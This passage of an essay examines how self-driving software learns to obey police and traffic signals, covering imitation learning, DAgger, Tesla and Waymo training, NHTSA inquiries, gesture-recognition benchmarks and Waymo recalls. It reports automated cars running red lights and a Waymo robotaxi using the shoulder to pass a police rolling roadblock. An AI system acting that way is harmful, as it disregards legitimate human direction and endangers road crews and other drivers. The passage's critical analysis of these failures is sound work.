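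Using history also has a risk. If a recorded driver has already passed two closure signs on the same street, he probably knows, perhaps from a radio report, that the road is open, and a clone could reasonably learn to expect him to pass the third. On its own trip, the clone may pass the first two by mistake. If it then takes its own actions as evidence that the road is open, as it did the driver's, it will pass the third without having heard any such report.

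### Better data, corrections and staged impostors

The simplest remedy is to collect more varied data. Recordings of officers in rain capes, at night and with no cars in front would weaken many accidental associations, so the clone would have to rely on whatever cues remained. Spencer and colleagues' argument gives some reason to expect this to work, provided the recordings contain the causes of people's responses and cover the situations the clone will meet. But variety can only make the clone a more accurate model of the people in the recordings. It can't reveal a radio report that the recordings left out, or show that people were wrong to obey a man in a rented uniform.

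Another approach is to take information away from the demonstrator. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) trained driving models on demonstrations from an expert program in the CARLA driving simulator. The program could react to cars and pedestrians that the learner's sensors couldn't detect. Restricting the program to what the learner could detect was one of several changes that together improved the learner's driving. A company could similarly have people drive from the camera feed with the radio off. Every reaction in the recordings would then have a visible cause, but the drivers would no longer make any good decisions that depended on the radio.

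A third reply is to let experts correct the clone while it drives. The best-known such method is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger has four steps.

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
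3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.

If a plain clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each decision on the expert's own trips, it may make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ decisions, because each error can lead to more. With DAgger, the bound grows only in proportion to $T$, as long as the expert can recover quickly from the clone's errors. Doubling the length of a trip therefore quadruples the bound for plain cloning but doubles it for DAgger.

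Ross and colleagues tried both on the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space. More laps from the human expert didn't help the plain clone, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the plain clone kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

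DAgger can fix the brake-light problem. When the clone heads for a pedestrian with the light off, the expert's answer is to brake, and enough of these answers teach the clone not to rely on the light. This may take many queries. On the versions of the tasks that included the previous action, de Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of queries for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper, far more than their own method. They also note that asking a human driver for help may be impossible in the dangerous situations where it would be most useful.

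DAgger has two weaknesses in dealing with impostors. A clone's driving errors take it to new places on the road but don't make fake officers appear, so the expert may never get to label one. And because the label is whatever the expert would do, if an impostor fools the expert, DAgger adds another example of obeying impostors to the data.

The remaining option is to add staged impostors to the data. Suppose a company adds 10,000 of them to the million signals in the invented example. If it records how drivers react, and they again obey 80%, the uniform rule disagrees with the data 2,020 times and the real-officer rule 8,080 times, a wider gap than before. If the company instead labels every staged impostor "do not obey", the uniform rule disagrees with the data 10,020 times and the real-officer rule still only 80.

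The second version works only as well as the staging. If all the impostors appear on the same test track in vests from the same supplier, a network can learn to distrust the track or the brand of vest, which is causal confusion again. Staging also can't help against a forgery that the sensors can't tell from the real thing. The labels have to come from somebody who knows who was entitled to direct traffic that day, so the clone learns from the company's records of who was an officer as well as from how drivers behaved.

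## Cars trained end to end on human driving

Tesla and Wayve sell driving software for ordinary cars, and both have committed to end-to-end driving, in which a learned model turns sensor data into a path or controls without hand-written rules in between. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI, explained the company's reasons in a conference keynote, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, and a post on X. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, his examples were small judgments, such as whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He called these "mini-trolley problems" and wrote that by training on human data, robots "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

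Tesla has also tried writing driving rules by hand. Its *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* (2023) describes explicit logic for yellow lights. The logic took into account how hard the car would have to brake, how long it would take to enter and clear the intersection, and how far across it would get before the light turned red. Engineers can calculate all of these. For example, a car traveling at 15 meters per second, 30 meters from the stop line, must decelerate at 3.75 meters per second squared to stop in time, which is firm but ordinary braking. Engineers have no comparable formula for telling whether a woman in a reflective vest is directing traffic or waiting for a bus.

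### How the training works

In a modular system, one program turns camera images into a list of objects, a second plans a path around them, and a third steers. Engineers decide what goes on the list. If an entry reads "pedestrian, 12 meters ahead, standing still", the planner receives no information that the pedestrian is a police officer with a raised arm.

End-to-end training lets the data decide what the first stage passes on. Suppose the network's vision part, with weights $w$, turns the observation $o$ into an internal description $z=f_w(o)$, and its planning part turns that into a predicted action $\hat a=g(z)$. Let $L$ measure how far $\hat a$ is from what the human driver did. By the chain rule,

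$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat a}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}$$

The left side is the gradient, which shows how to change the vision weights to reduce the error. If the driver stopped for a raised arm and the network predicted driving on, $L$ is large, and the correction passes back through the planner into the vision part. After enough such corrections, $z$ will carry information about arms, even though no engineer specified them as something to detect. In Elluswamy's words, "gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs".

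The same mechanism can pick up a flashing light, a parked patrol car or the direction an officer is facing. This is the best technical reason to expect a clone to learn conventions that nobody could write down. The mechanism also leaves these systems vulnerable to causal confusion, as with the dashboard brake light.

Tesla's other argument is scale. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* describes selecting training data from millions of customers' cars, and Elluswamy says the fleet can supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. If a driver meets someone directing traffic once in every 1,000 hours (an invented figure), the fleet meets about 4,400 of them a day, so examples of real officers in rain capes should not be scarce. If one in 10,000 of the people directing traffic is an impostor, the rate invented earlier, the fleet also meets about 160 impostors a year,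 and nothing in the recordings identifies them as impostors.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, makes a more commercial argument in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Wayve supplies several carmakers, including Nissan, and Kendall says that building a separate network for each application would overload the company. He wants one large model that adapts quickly to each customer's needs. Such a model would help with traffic gestures, because the sixteen Korean police signals are of limited use elsewhere, and retraining a general model on local driving might be cheaper than writing a new rulebook for each country. Kendall's argument is a reason to want a model that generalizes, but it doesn't show that Wayve's model can interpret a police officer's arm signals.

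The developers' case is strongest for learning what a signal means. If drivers consistently stop for one gesture and go for another, a large network with plenty of examples should learn the difference. Elluswamy's claim about values is weaker, because recordings show what people did, and people often act against rules they would defend. The pedestrians who followed a well-dressed man across the street against the light probably did not believe that a suit gave him the authority to override it.

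### Waymo's case against imitation alone

Researchers at Waymo (which runs driverless taxis), Google and Berkeley had already argued in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) that human driving data are not sufficient. They point out that a cloned policy learns only that people rarely do the things that lead to a crash, and never explicitly that a crash is bad. This is little help in dangerous situations that the recordings barely cover.

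They added reinforcement learning, in which a policy practices, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behavior to earn a higher numerical reward. Their combined objective was

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the expected total reward $R$ when the policy drives, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between zero and one. The second is the cloning formula again, averaged over the recorded situations and actions in the dataset $\mathcal D$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. Both terms guide the policy where there are plenty of demonstrations, but where there are none, the guidance comes mainly from the reward.

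Lu and colleagues used a deliberately simple reward that penalized the car for getting too close to other vehicles and for leaving the road, and left everything else about good driving to imitation. A car lost no points if it was at least a meter from the nearest vehicle, and 0.6 points if it was 0.4 meters away. The road penalty began a meter inside the edge and reached its maximum of two points a meter outside it.

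The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model ranked segments by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash, or nearly crash, when replaying them in simulation. All the methods worked best when policies were trained on the hardest 10% of segments, and the table gives the results for those policies. A failure is a segment in which the car hit something or left the road.

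| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of test segments | Failures, all test segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavioral cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy cut failures by 55% compared with plain cloning and by 38% compared with the stronger imitation method, the figure Lu and colleagues emphasize. Over all the test segments, the stronger imitation method did slightly better than the combined policy, though the gap was about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined policy also covered less ground, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress recovered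 much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

Cars trained by reinforcement learning alone swerved and accelerated abruptly, and one was hit from behind after it slowed down in an intersection. Imitation evidently supplied something that the two penalties left out.

Neither the reward nor the definition of failure used by Lu and colleagues covers traffic lights, signs or officers, so a car that ran a red light without hitting anyone would count as a success. They acknowledge that their combined policy learns traffic rules only through imitation, and that this caused a few of its failures. They sorted 40 of its failures and 40 of the stronger imitation method's by type. The combined policy had fewer side-swipes (eight against 16) and left the road less often (two against eight), but it had seven crashes from straying into another lane or merging badly, while the imitation method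 had none. The sample is small, but it suggests that rewarding one aspect of driving can weaken habits learned only through imitation.

Their experiment provides even less evidence about officers. The inputs they list are vehicles, road layout, traffic lights and the route, so the policy could not detect an officer's raised arm. Selecting segments by crash risk would also tend to miss a calm junction where an officer is waving cars through. Other road users replayed their recorded movements, so an officer in the simulation couldn't react to a car that responded wrongly to a signal.

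Lu and colleagues suggest adding obedience to traffic rules to the reward. This is straightforward for traffic lights, because the simulator records which ones are red. A reward for obeying officers would need the same labels that staged impostors need. Without those labels, rewarding the car for stopping at every raised arm would train mimicry more thoroughly than cloning does.

The paper describes a research policy tested in simulation and does not report that Waymo used it in its taxis. It is good evidence that rewards can make up for some of what imitation lacks, but it doesn't show how the software in a Waymo taxi in 2026 learned to respond to a police officer.

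### Tesla's claims about signals

Tesla doesn't rely on imitation alone either. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reproduces the release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla says in the notes that it "upgraded" the reinforcement learning stage of training, so an earlier version of that stage already existed. According to the copy of the notes on EVwire, an electric-vehicle news site, Tesla also added rewards for "proactive safety" around small animals and improved the handling of complicated traffic lights through reinforcement learning on difficult examples from customers' cars.

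In the notes, Tesla claims an "enhanced response" to emergency vehicles and school buses and a better understanding of traffic signs. It doesn't report how often the previous or new version fails to yield to an ambulance. It also doesn't explain whether the improvement came from more recordings of people yielding, from a reward, or from better vision. A customer can reasonably treat the notes as a list of what Tesla worked on, but not as a measurement of the results.

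Some drivers report failures that readers of the notes would not expect. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert (2026) relays one driver's account that a car running version 14.3.7 did not stop at an active railroad crossing and nearly drove into a train. If the account is right, the system failed to obey a plain, official and urgent signal. But this is one account, and nobody counted the crossings where the same software stopped. An independent test would need to count both attempts and failures, preferably across different crossings, weather and traffic.

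### The federal inquiry

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Tesla's driving system on October 7, 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles and is based on 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports concern cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes, and some allege that cars tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. Because a human must supervise FSD, NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to step in.

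Six of the crashes happened after a car entered an intersection against a red light. In at least some of these incidents, the car had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

A car that stops at a red light and then drives off has presumably detected something. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that investigators inferred a fault in the system's decisions rather than its vision. The document that opened the regulator's investigation doesn't state that conclusion, and it includes complaints that the car failed to detect or display the light correctly. The system might have read a light meant for another lane or used an incorrect map. It might also have learned to move when neighboring cars do, which would be causal confusion, but no public evidence shows that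 it did.

NHTSA has requested records that could distinguish between some of these possibilities. By December 2025 it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, and had added railroad crossings to its definition of the suspected defect. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to provide a timeline for each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must cover what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. If the system correctly classified the light as red and still planned to go, the fault was in the decision. That would not show whether imitation or reinforcement learning had produced the fault, and none of the letter's eleven questions is specifically about training data or rewards.

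At Tesla's request, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most answers from January 19 to February 23, 2026. Tesla had said that 8,313 records still needed checking by hand and it could prepare detailed answers on only about ten incidents a week. By September 2, 2026, according to Sina, the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of the regulator's process, and had not led to a recall. It is separate from two other federal inquiries that Electrek described in March 2026, one into FSD in poor visibility and the other into how Tesla reports crashes.

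The reports justify an investigation, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Many drivers never file complaints, several reports may describe the same event, and a rate would also require the number of miles driven with FSD on, which NHTSA has requested. The inquiry may also reveal little about how FSD responds to human authority. Its definition of the defect covers lights, signs, lane markings and railroad crossings but does not mention police officers, hand signals or emergency vehicles, although NHTSA has kept the option of considering other violations.

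In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a newer complaint, a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The evidence so far is four reports, three of them from social media, and the review will decide whether to grant the petition. The allegation bears on how long an order holds, because a school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours. If the drivers in Tesla's training data often ignored those limits, a model that imitated them faithfully would too.

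### What the public can find out about training

The 2022 policy from Lu and colleagues is the best documented of these systems publicly, though it matters least on the road. Lu and colleagues published its objective, reward formulas, dataset size and source, and failure rates. Tesla has described FSD's general design, its use of customers' recordings and its reinforcement learning stage. Tesla's talks and release notes don't give the full reward, the reward's weight relative to imitation, or the number of recorded encounters with police officers and how those drivers responded. Kendall's argument for Wayve's approach also lacks these details.

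Crash records fill few of these gaps. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a July 2025 crash in New Jersey. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance systems, but Tesla had told the regulator that it had verified one was engaged. The public record does not specify whether this was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, and Tesla redacted three fields of its report. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with more federal records. Tesla can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers to the inquiry confidential.

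Even if FSD was driving the car in New Jersey, it could have failed to stop for several reasons. The cameras may have missed the stop sign, the model may have copied drivers who roll through such signs, or a reward for smooth progress, if Tesla uses one, may have outweighed the learned tendency to stop. Only the second explanation would count against imitation itself, and telling it apart from the others would require the car's logs and the training recordings of drivers at similar signs.

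## Traffic officers' hand signals and the robotaxi that moved off too soon

An end-to-end network may well learn what a police officer's raised arm means, but people outside the company that built it can't easily check. Developers can instead build a separate program that recognizes gestures and passes the result to the rest of the driving software. Researchers can test such a program by itself, and their published tests give a fair idea of how well machines recognize hand signals. The tests show much less about how well machines judge how long an order lasts, which a Waymo robotaxi got wrong when it moved off too soon.

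### From video to a command

Gesture programs typically work in three steps.

1. Pose estimation finds a person in each video frame and marks the joints, which produces a stick figure.
2. A sequence model, a neural network for data that arrive in order, processes the stick figure's movement over several frames.
3. The network outputs a class label, such as "stop" or "go", from a fixed list.

The first public dataset for training such programs on traffic control dates from 2020. Wiederer and colleagues recorded 250 sequences, about 140 minutes in all, of actors directing imaginary cars at a T-junction and a crossroads. They staged the scenes because existing driving datasets contained no traffic controllers and the researchers were not allowed to record in real traffic. The actors started with standard European gestures and later made up their own. They also scratched their faces and looked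 at their watches, so a network could learn to ignore such movements.

Every moment in the recordings has one of four labels: "stop", "go", "clear" (an order to empty the junction) or "inactive". The three commands look rather different from one another.

| Command | Times given with a still arm | Times given with a moving arm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 509 | 42 |
| Clear | 166 | 0 |
| Go | 270 | 526 |

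Wiederer and colleagues found the moving "go" gestures particularly challenging because they resemble everyday movements. A car that mistakes a scratch for a wave may drive into a junction.

The labels describe what the traffic controller is doing at each moment. When an officer lowers an arm after stopping traffic, the right label is presumably "inactive", although under the Vienna convention the drivers may still have to wait. A classifier could therefore get every label right without giving the car all the information it needs, so another part of the software has to keep track of the order to stop.

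### How well the programs do

Researchers often score these programs by F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. For the "stop" gesture, precision $P$ is the share of the program's "stop" labels that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of real stop signals that the program labels "stop". Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect program scores 1, and one that never labels a stop signal correctly scores 0.

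*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested whether three general vision-language models could read gestures without special training. The models were small enough to run offline on one graphics card. They had to choose among nine labels, including "stop", "reverse", "follow" and "hail". Their F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 for a baseline that used descriptions by licensed drivers.

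In a quick trial beforehand, Bossen and colleagues showed several models a man signaling "stop" with one arm. One model described his gesture as resembling "a farting sound or action". ChatGPT-4o did better on that picture, but it described a girl with both arms at her sides as raising one.

The main test used only eight clips, each one to four seconds long, of a single actor standing against a white wall one or two meters from the camera. The actor's gestures were natural but unofficial, which may be why even the human baseline was well below 1. The models received eight frames at a time, about a quarter of a second of video if the frames were consecutive. A slow wave can take much longer, and Bossen and colleagues acknowledge that this window may be too short. Their results are good evidence against putting those three models in charge of a car in 2025, but they show little about the much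 larger models available at the end of 2026.

Programs built for this task score far higher. Li, Gao and Fu (2026), in *RSC-GestureNet*, trained and tested one on about two and a half hours of video (134,424 labeled frames) of Chinese traffic officers giving one of eight commands or none. Roughly half the frames were for testing. Every four frames, the program makes a new prediction from the last 32 frames, or 2.1 seconds. It never uses later frames, since a car on the road would not have them.

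Li and colleagues compared RSC-GestureNet with other programs on the same videos. MD-GCN and HLP-GCN are earlier designs for recognizing traffic gestures that also treat the body as a network of connected joints. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all nine labels, and the delay is the time from the start of a command to the program's first correct answer.

| Program | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Delay |
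|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common label | 56.6% | 8.0% | none correct |
| HLP-GCN | 89.1% | 87.6% | 0.31 s |
| MD-GCN | 90.1% | 88.5% | 0.26 s |
| RSC-GestureNet | 93.3% | 91.7% | 0.15 s |

The first row shows why accuracy alone can mislead. A program that always gives the most common label is right 56.6% of the time. Its F1 is 72.3% for that label but zero for the other eight, so its average F1 is only 8.0%.

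RSC-GestureNet's lead over the two earlier designs is less certain than its own score. The original code for those designs was not public, so Li and colleagues rebuilt both from published descriptions, and the original developers might have got better results from them. The delay also excludes the time a car would need to process the video, plan and brake.

An accuracy of 93.3% means about one prediction in 15 is wrong. At nearly four predictions a second, that averages about one wrong label every four seconds, though the errors are probably more frequent when an officer changes gestures, because those moments are harder to label. So a car can't simply act on each label as it arrives.

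### A program that can decline to answer

Li and colleagues took several precautions against dangerous errors. Poor light, blur or distance can make pose estimation misplace a wrist or an elbow, so the program gives each joint a reliability score and relies less on the doubtful ones. During training, it also incurs an extra penalty for confusing "stop" with an order to move:

$$\text{extra penalty}=0.18\sum_{k\in M}p_k$$

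Here $M$ is the set of moving commands, such as "forward" and "left turn", and $p_k$ is the probability that the program gives to command $k$ when the officer is signaling "stop". If the program gives 70% to "stop" and the other 30% to moving commands, the ordinary penalty is about 0.36 and the extra penalty adds 0.05, which is a fairly gentle push toward caution.

The program issues a command only if its last $K$ predictions agree and its confidence in the latest one is above a threshold. In the main tests, $K$ was one and the threshold was 51%, so a single prediction with slightly more than half confidence was enough. Li and colleagues tried larger values of $K$, which made the output flicker less but also made it slower and less accurate.

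The label "no gesture" means that the program can see the officer well enough to conclude that there is no command. But when the program declines to answer, an officer might be signaling "stop" behind a bus. If the planner followed the traffic light in both cases, the car would act as if any officer it couldn't see were absent.

The benchmark contains few chances to make that mistake. Pose estimation failed to find a body in only 563 of the 134,424 frames, less than 40 seconds of video. Li and colleagues also tested the program on artificially damaged input, including dark and blurred images, and it was more robust than the others they tried, but the officer was still in the picture. A test of whether a car remembers an order would need to hide the officer completely for several seconds and check what the car did during that time.

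### Who may direct traffic

These scores don't measure whether a program can tell who is entitled to make a gesture. A program can't learn this from the Chinese videos or the actors' recordings from 2020, because both show only people in the role of traffic controller.

Bossen and colleagues separate "formal" scenes, in which an officer or someone with similar authority directs traffic, from "informal" ones, in which nobody has that authority. They argue that a car should pay attention to gestures in both. A pedestrian at a blind corner may see an oncoming truck that the driver can't, and the pedestrian's warning is useful even though it isn't an order.

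A car can't identify everyone who is authorized to direct traffic by looking only for police. In Korea, for example, assistants and volunteers direct traffic too. A recognition system for Korea would have to accept all of them and reject someone who had bought a similar vest. The main visible evidence would be clothing, position and conduct.

Clothing is the easiest of these to detect and probably the easiest to fake. Uniforms vary between countries and police forces, rain gear covers them, and anyone can buy a reflective vest. RSC-GestureNet receives 12 numbers that summarize the colors around the officer. These might reflect a large patch of bright yellow, but they aren't enough to tell a real badge from a toy one.

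Position is somewhat better evidence. Someone who stands in the middle of a junction beside a patrol car and a row of cones is more likely to be in charge than someone on the pavement. Bossen and colleagues filmed such scenes during a bike race, from a lone officer with a few cones to junctions that police vehicles had blocked. An impostor can easily walk into a junction and set out cheap cones, but a convincing patrol car is harder to obtain. Position can also mislead when nobody is pretending, because a real officer may direct traffic from the curb, and a driver whose car has broken down may stand in the road and wave.

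Conduct takes longer to judge. A traffic controller usually stops one stream of cars, lets another through and then changes over, while someone waving to a friend does not. But an impostor can learn this routine by watching an officer for ten minutes. The response of other drivers is weaker evidence than it seems. Bickman's pedestrians readily obeyed a fake guard, and drivers may be no harder to fool. Once the first few drivers obey an impostor, the scene looks like properly directed traffic.

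A program could combine the three with Bayes' rule. If the cues are independent, it multiplies the initial odds that the person is authorized by one ratio for each cue:

$$\text{final odds}=\text{initial odds}\times\prod_{j}\frac{P(\text{cue }j\mid\text{authorized})}{P(\text{cue }j\mid\text{unauthorized})}$$

In an example with invented numbers, four unauthorized people wave at a car from the road for every authorized person who does, so the initial odds of authority are 1 to 4. Official-looking clothing is 30 times as common among the authorized, standing in the middle of the junction is 10 times as common, and directing several streams of traffic in turn is also 10 times as common. For someone who shows all three cues, multiplying these figures gives odds of 750 to 1 in favor of authority. This is probably too high, because cues that usually occur together shouldn't each count in full.

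The larger problem is that the ratios describe people who happen to be in the road, few of whom are trying to pass as officers. A deliberate impostor displays all three cues about as often as a real officer does, so each ratio for telling the two apart is close to one, and the cues barely change the odds.

How sure the car needs to be of someone's authority depends on whether the gesture means go or stop. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, an article for the electric-car site InsideEVs, Hogan raises the case of someone who isn't a police officer waving a car through a red light. If obeying a fake wave would be 1,000 times as harmful as ignoring a real one, the car should go only when the odds that the person has authority are above 1,000 to 1, so 750 to 1 isn't enough. For a raised arm, ignoring a real signal is the worse mistake, so quite weak evidence justifies stopping. Even when the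 car can't tell who is waving, it can make obeying less dangerous by checking for itself that the cross traffic has stopped, as a careful human driver would.

### The hand-signal recall

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something "temporarily obstructed" the officer.

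NHTSA warns in its notice that a car with the defect may stop for an officer's hand signals but then fail to stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report. Entering the intersection without permission raises the risk of a crash.

These accounts suggest that the car recognized the signal and at first responded correctly. Software that scored better on a gesture benchmark might not have prevented the collision, because the failure came after the car had stopped. The accounts do not establish whether the software failed to retain the order, treated the officer's disappearance as the end of it, or went back to following the traffic light for some other reason. None of them attributes the failure to imitation of human drivers or to any other training method.

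Press reports disagree about how many cars were involved, but the number to use is 4,488, which comes from the notice. All of them have Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the same number and says it appears to be the whole US fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a summary of press coverage, mentions a report that put the number at 3,871. That figure probably came from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which concerns a separate recall over freeway construction zones in June, when the fleet was smaller.

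The coverage also gives two dates for the software update. According to the notice, the recall covers cars running software older than an update of September 17, 2026, while Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on November 6. These can both be right if Waymo released the corrected software in September and finished installing it across the fleet about seven weeks later. If so, some cars still had the defect in October, but every car had the new software almost two weeks before Waymo filed the recall. Waymo owns these cars and could fix them all with software, whereas the owner of an ordinary car might have to visit a dealer after a recall.

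Claims Journal reported that the update was meant to make the cars respond better to manual commands at intersections from "law enforcement or other emergency personnel". Waymo hasn't explained in these accounts how the update does this. It might make a car remember an order for longer, wait for an explicit signal to go, or move more cautiously whenever an officer is nearby. An outside tester could tell the first two apart, because they would produce the same behavior when a passing bus briefly hid the officer but different behavior when a parked truck hid the officer for several minutes.

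It is also unclear whom the update covers. Hogan says Waymo's cars struggle when officers or city workers control an intersection by hand. A city worker may be entitled to direct traffic but isn't obviously "emergency personnel".

### Remembering an order

Hogan also asks what happens if a car loses sight of the person directing traffic. Human drivers usually find this easy. If an officer has told them to stop and a passing truck blocks their view, they keep waiting because the order still stands.

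Software can do the same with a simple memory. Let $g_t$ be the gesture label at time $t$, and let $h_t$ be the order that the car treats as being in force:

$$h_t=\begin{cases}g_t & \text{if } g_t \text{ is "stop" or "go"}\\ h_{t-1} & \text{if } g_t \text{ is "inactive" or "not visible"}\end{cases}$$

The second line makes the car keep the previous order until a new one arrives. The table compares this car with one that uses only the current label, at a junction with a green traffic light.

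| What the camera records | Label | Car without memory | Car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer raises an arm | Stop | Waits | Waits |
| Officer lowers the arm | Inactive | Drives on | Waits |
| Truck blocks the view | Not visible | Drives on | Waits |
| Officer waves the car on | Go | Drives on | Drives on |

Under this rule, if the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves without waving, the car with memory waits forever. It needs another way to recognize that the order is over, such as detecting that the officer has left or that the traffic around it has returned to normal.

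A timer is the simplest addition, but engineers would need to choose its length carefully. Suppose stop orders at a junction end at random moments, after 40 seconds on average. The probability that an order is still in force $s$ seconds after the car loses sight of the officer is then $e^{-s/40}$. After three seconds it is 93%, so a truck briefly blocking the view gives the car almost no reason to move. After two minutes it has fallen to 5%, but a one-in-twenty chance of driving into cross traffic is still far too high for the car to set off without looking. When the timer runs out, the car should therefore look for more evidence or ask a person for help, rather than treat it as permission to go.

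Recordings of human drivers contain the right behavior here, because people do wait behind trucks. But a clone can learn it only if its input goes back far enough. With a 2.1-second window like RSC-GestureNet's, a truck that blocks the view for three seconds leaves the officer out of the input entirely. The input then shows only a green light and a stationary car, as it could if the driver were looking at a phone. A clone trained on both drivers would learn to wait some of the time, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two cases.

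A longer window would restore the officer to the input, but it would also include more of the car's own recent behavior. A clone with the inertia problem would stay stopped behind the truck only because it had been stopped a moment earlier. It would pass this test but might then fail to move when the officer waved it on. A tester would need to check both that the car waits and that it moves off when waved on, and also try junctions where it had stopped for some unrelated reason.

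### A traffic break on Interstate 280

A gesture program has a list of signals to look for, but an order from police can involve no hand signal or sign. In November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, also called a rolling roadblock, on Interstate 280 in California, and a Waymo robotaxi tried to get past.

In a traffic break, as Hogan describes it, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This opens a gap ahead where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get by before the police blocked the shoulder too. The incident contributed to California's decision to bar Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways.

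Overtaking the patrol car matters even if the robotaxi hits nothing. Suppose the patrol car leads traffic at 30 miles per hour toward a fallen ladder five miles away. The drivers behind it will take ten minutes to get there, while those already ahead and driving at 65 miles per hour will take about four minutes and 40 seconds. That gives the crew more than five minutes to walk onto the road and pick up the ladder. A robotaxi that overtakes the patrol car at the start can arrive while they are doing it. Hogan thinks Waymo's cars are good enough at avoiding collisions that this would probably not have ended badly, but he accepts that even a small chance of harm is too much.

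Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he encountered his first one after moving to California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police, because an officer weaving across the road with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. He worked out the order from what the police seemed to be trying to do. He adds that no other driver would have gone past. He can't know that, though most people would surely have hesitated.

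The three-step gesture program can't read the signal in this case. The officer is inside a car, so there is no useful stick figure, and none of RSC-GestureNet's nine labels means "stay behind me". The signal is the movement of the whole vehicle together with its lights. A planner that treated the patrol car as just a slow vehicle might look for a way around it, such as the shoulder. Neither Hogan nor Rivers reports why the Waymo did what it did. Hogan says only that self-driving software can't always interpret new situations.

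It is easier to tell who is giving the order here than at a junction. A marked patrol car is harder to fake than a vest, and it would be hard to weave a fake one across a busy freeway without attracting real police. The meaning and extent of the order are harder to determine. It covers every lane and, as the Waymo's attempt showed, the shoulder. It lasts until the police let traffic go, even if the patrol car moves to the far side and leaves a lane open for a few seconds. A car that obeyed only while the patrol car was directly in front would take that lane.

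Recordings of traffic breaks would help teach a clone what to do, but most of them, like recordings of queues at a junction where an officer is directing traffic, would show drivers reacting to the car in front rather than to the officer. If a break holds back 200 cars on a four-lane freeway, only about four have the patrol car directly ahead.

Hogan expects companies to deal with such cases as they come up, "recall by recall", much as human drivers learn from experience. The hand-signal recall partly supports this view, since Waymo had updated the whole fleet before it filed the paperwork. But an update for manual commands at intersections would not obviously help a car behind a weaving patrol car on a freeway. The approach works best for situations that recur in much the same form, so it is less suited to signals that officers improvise.

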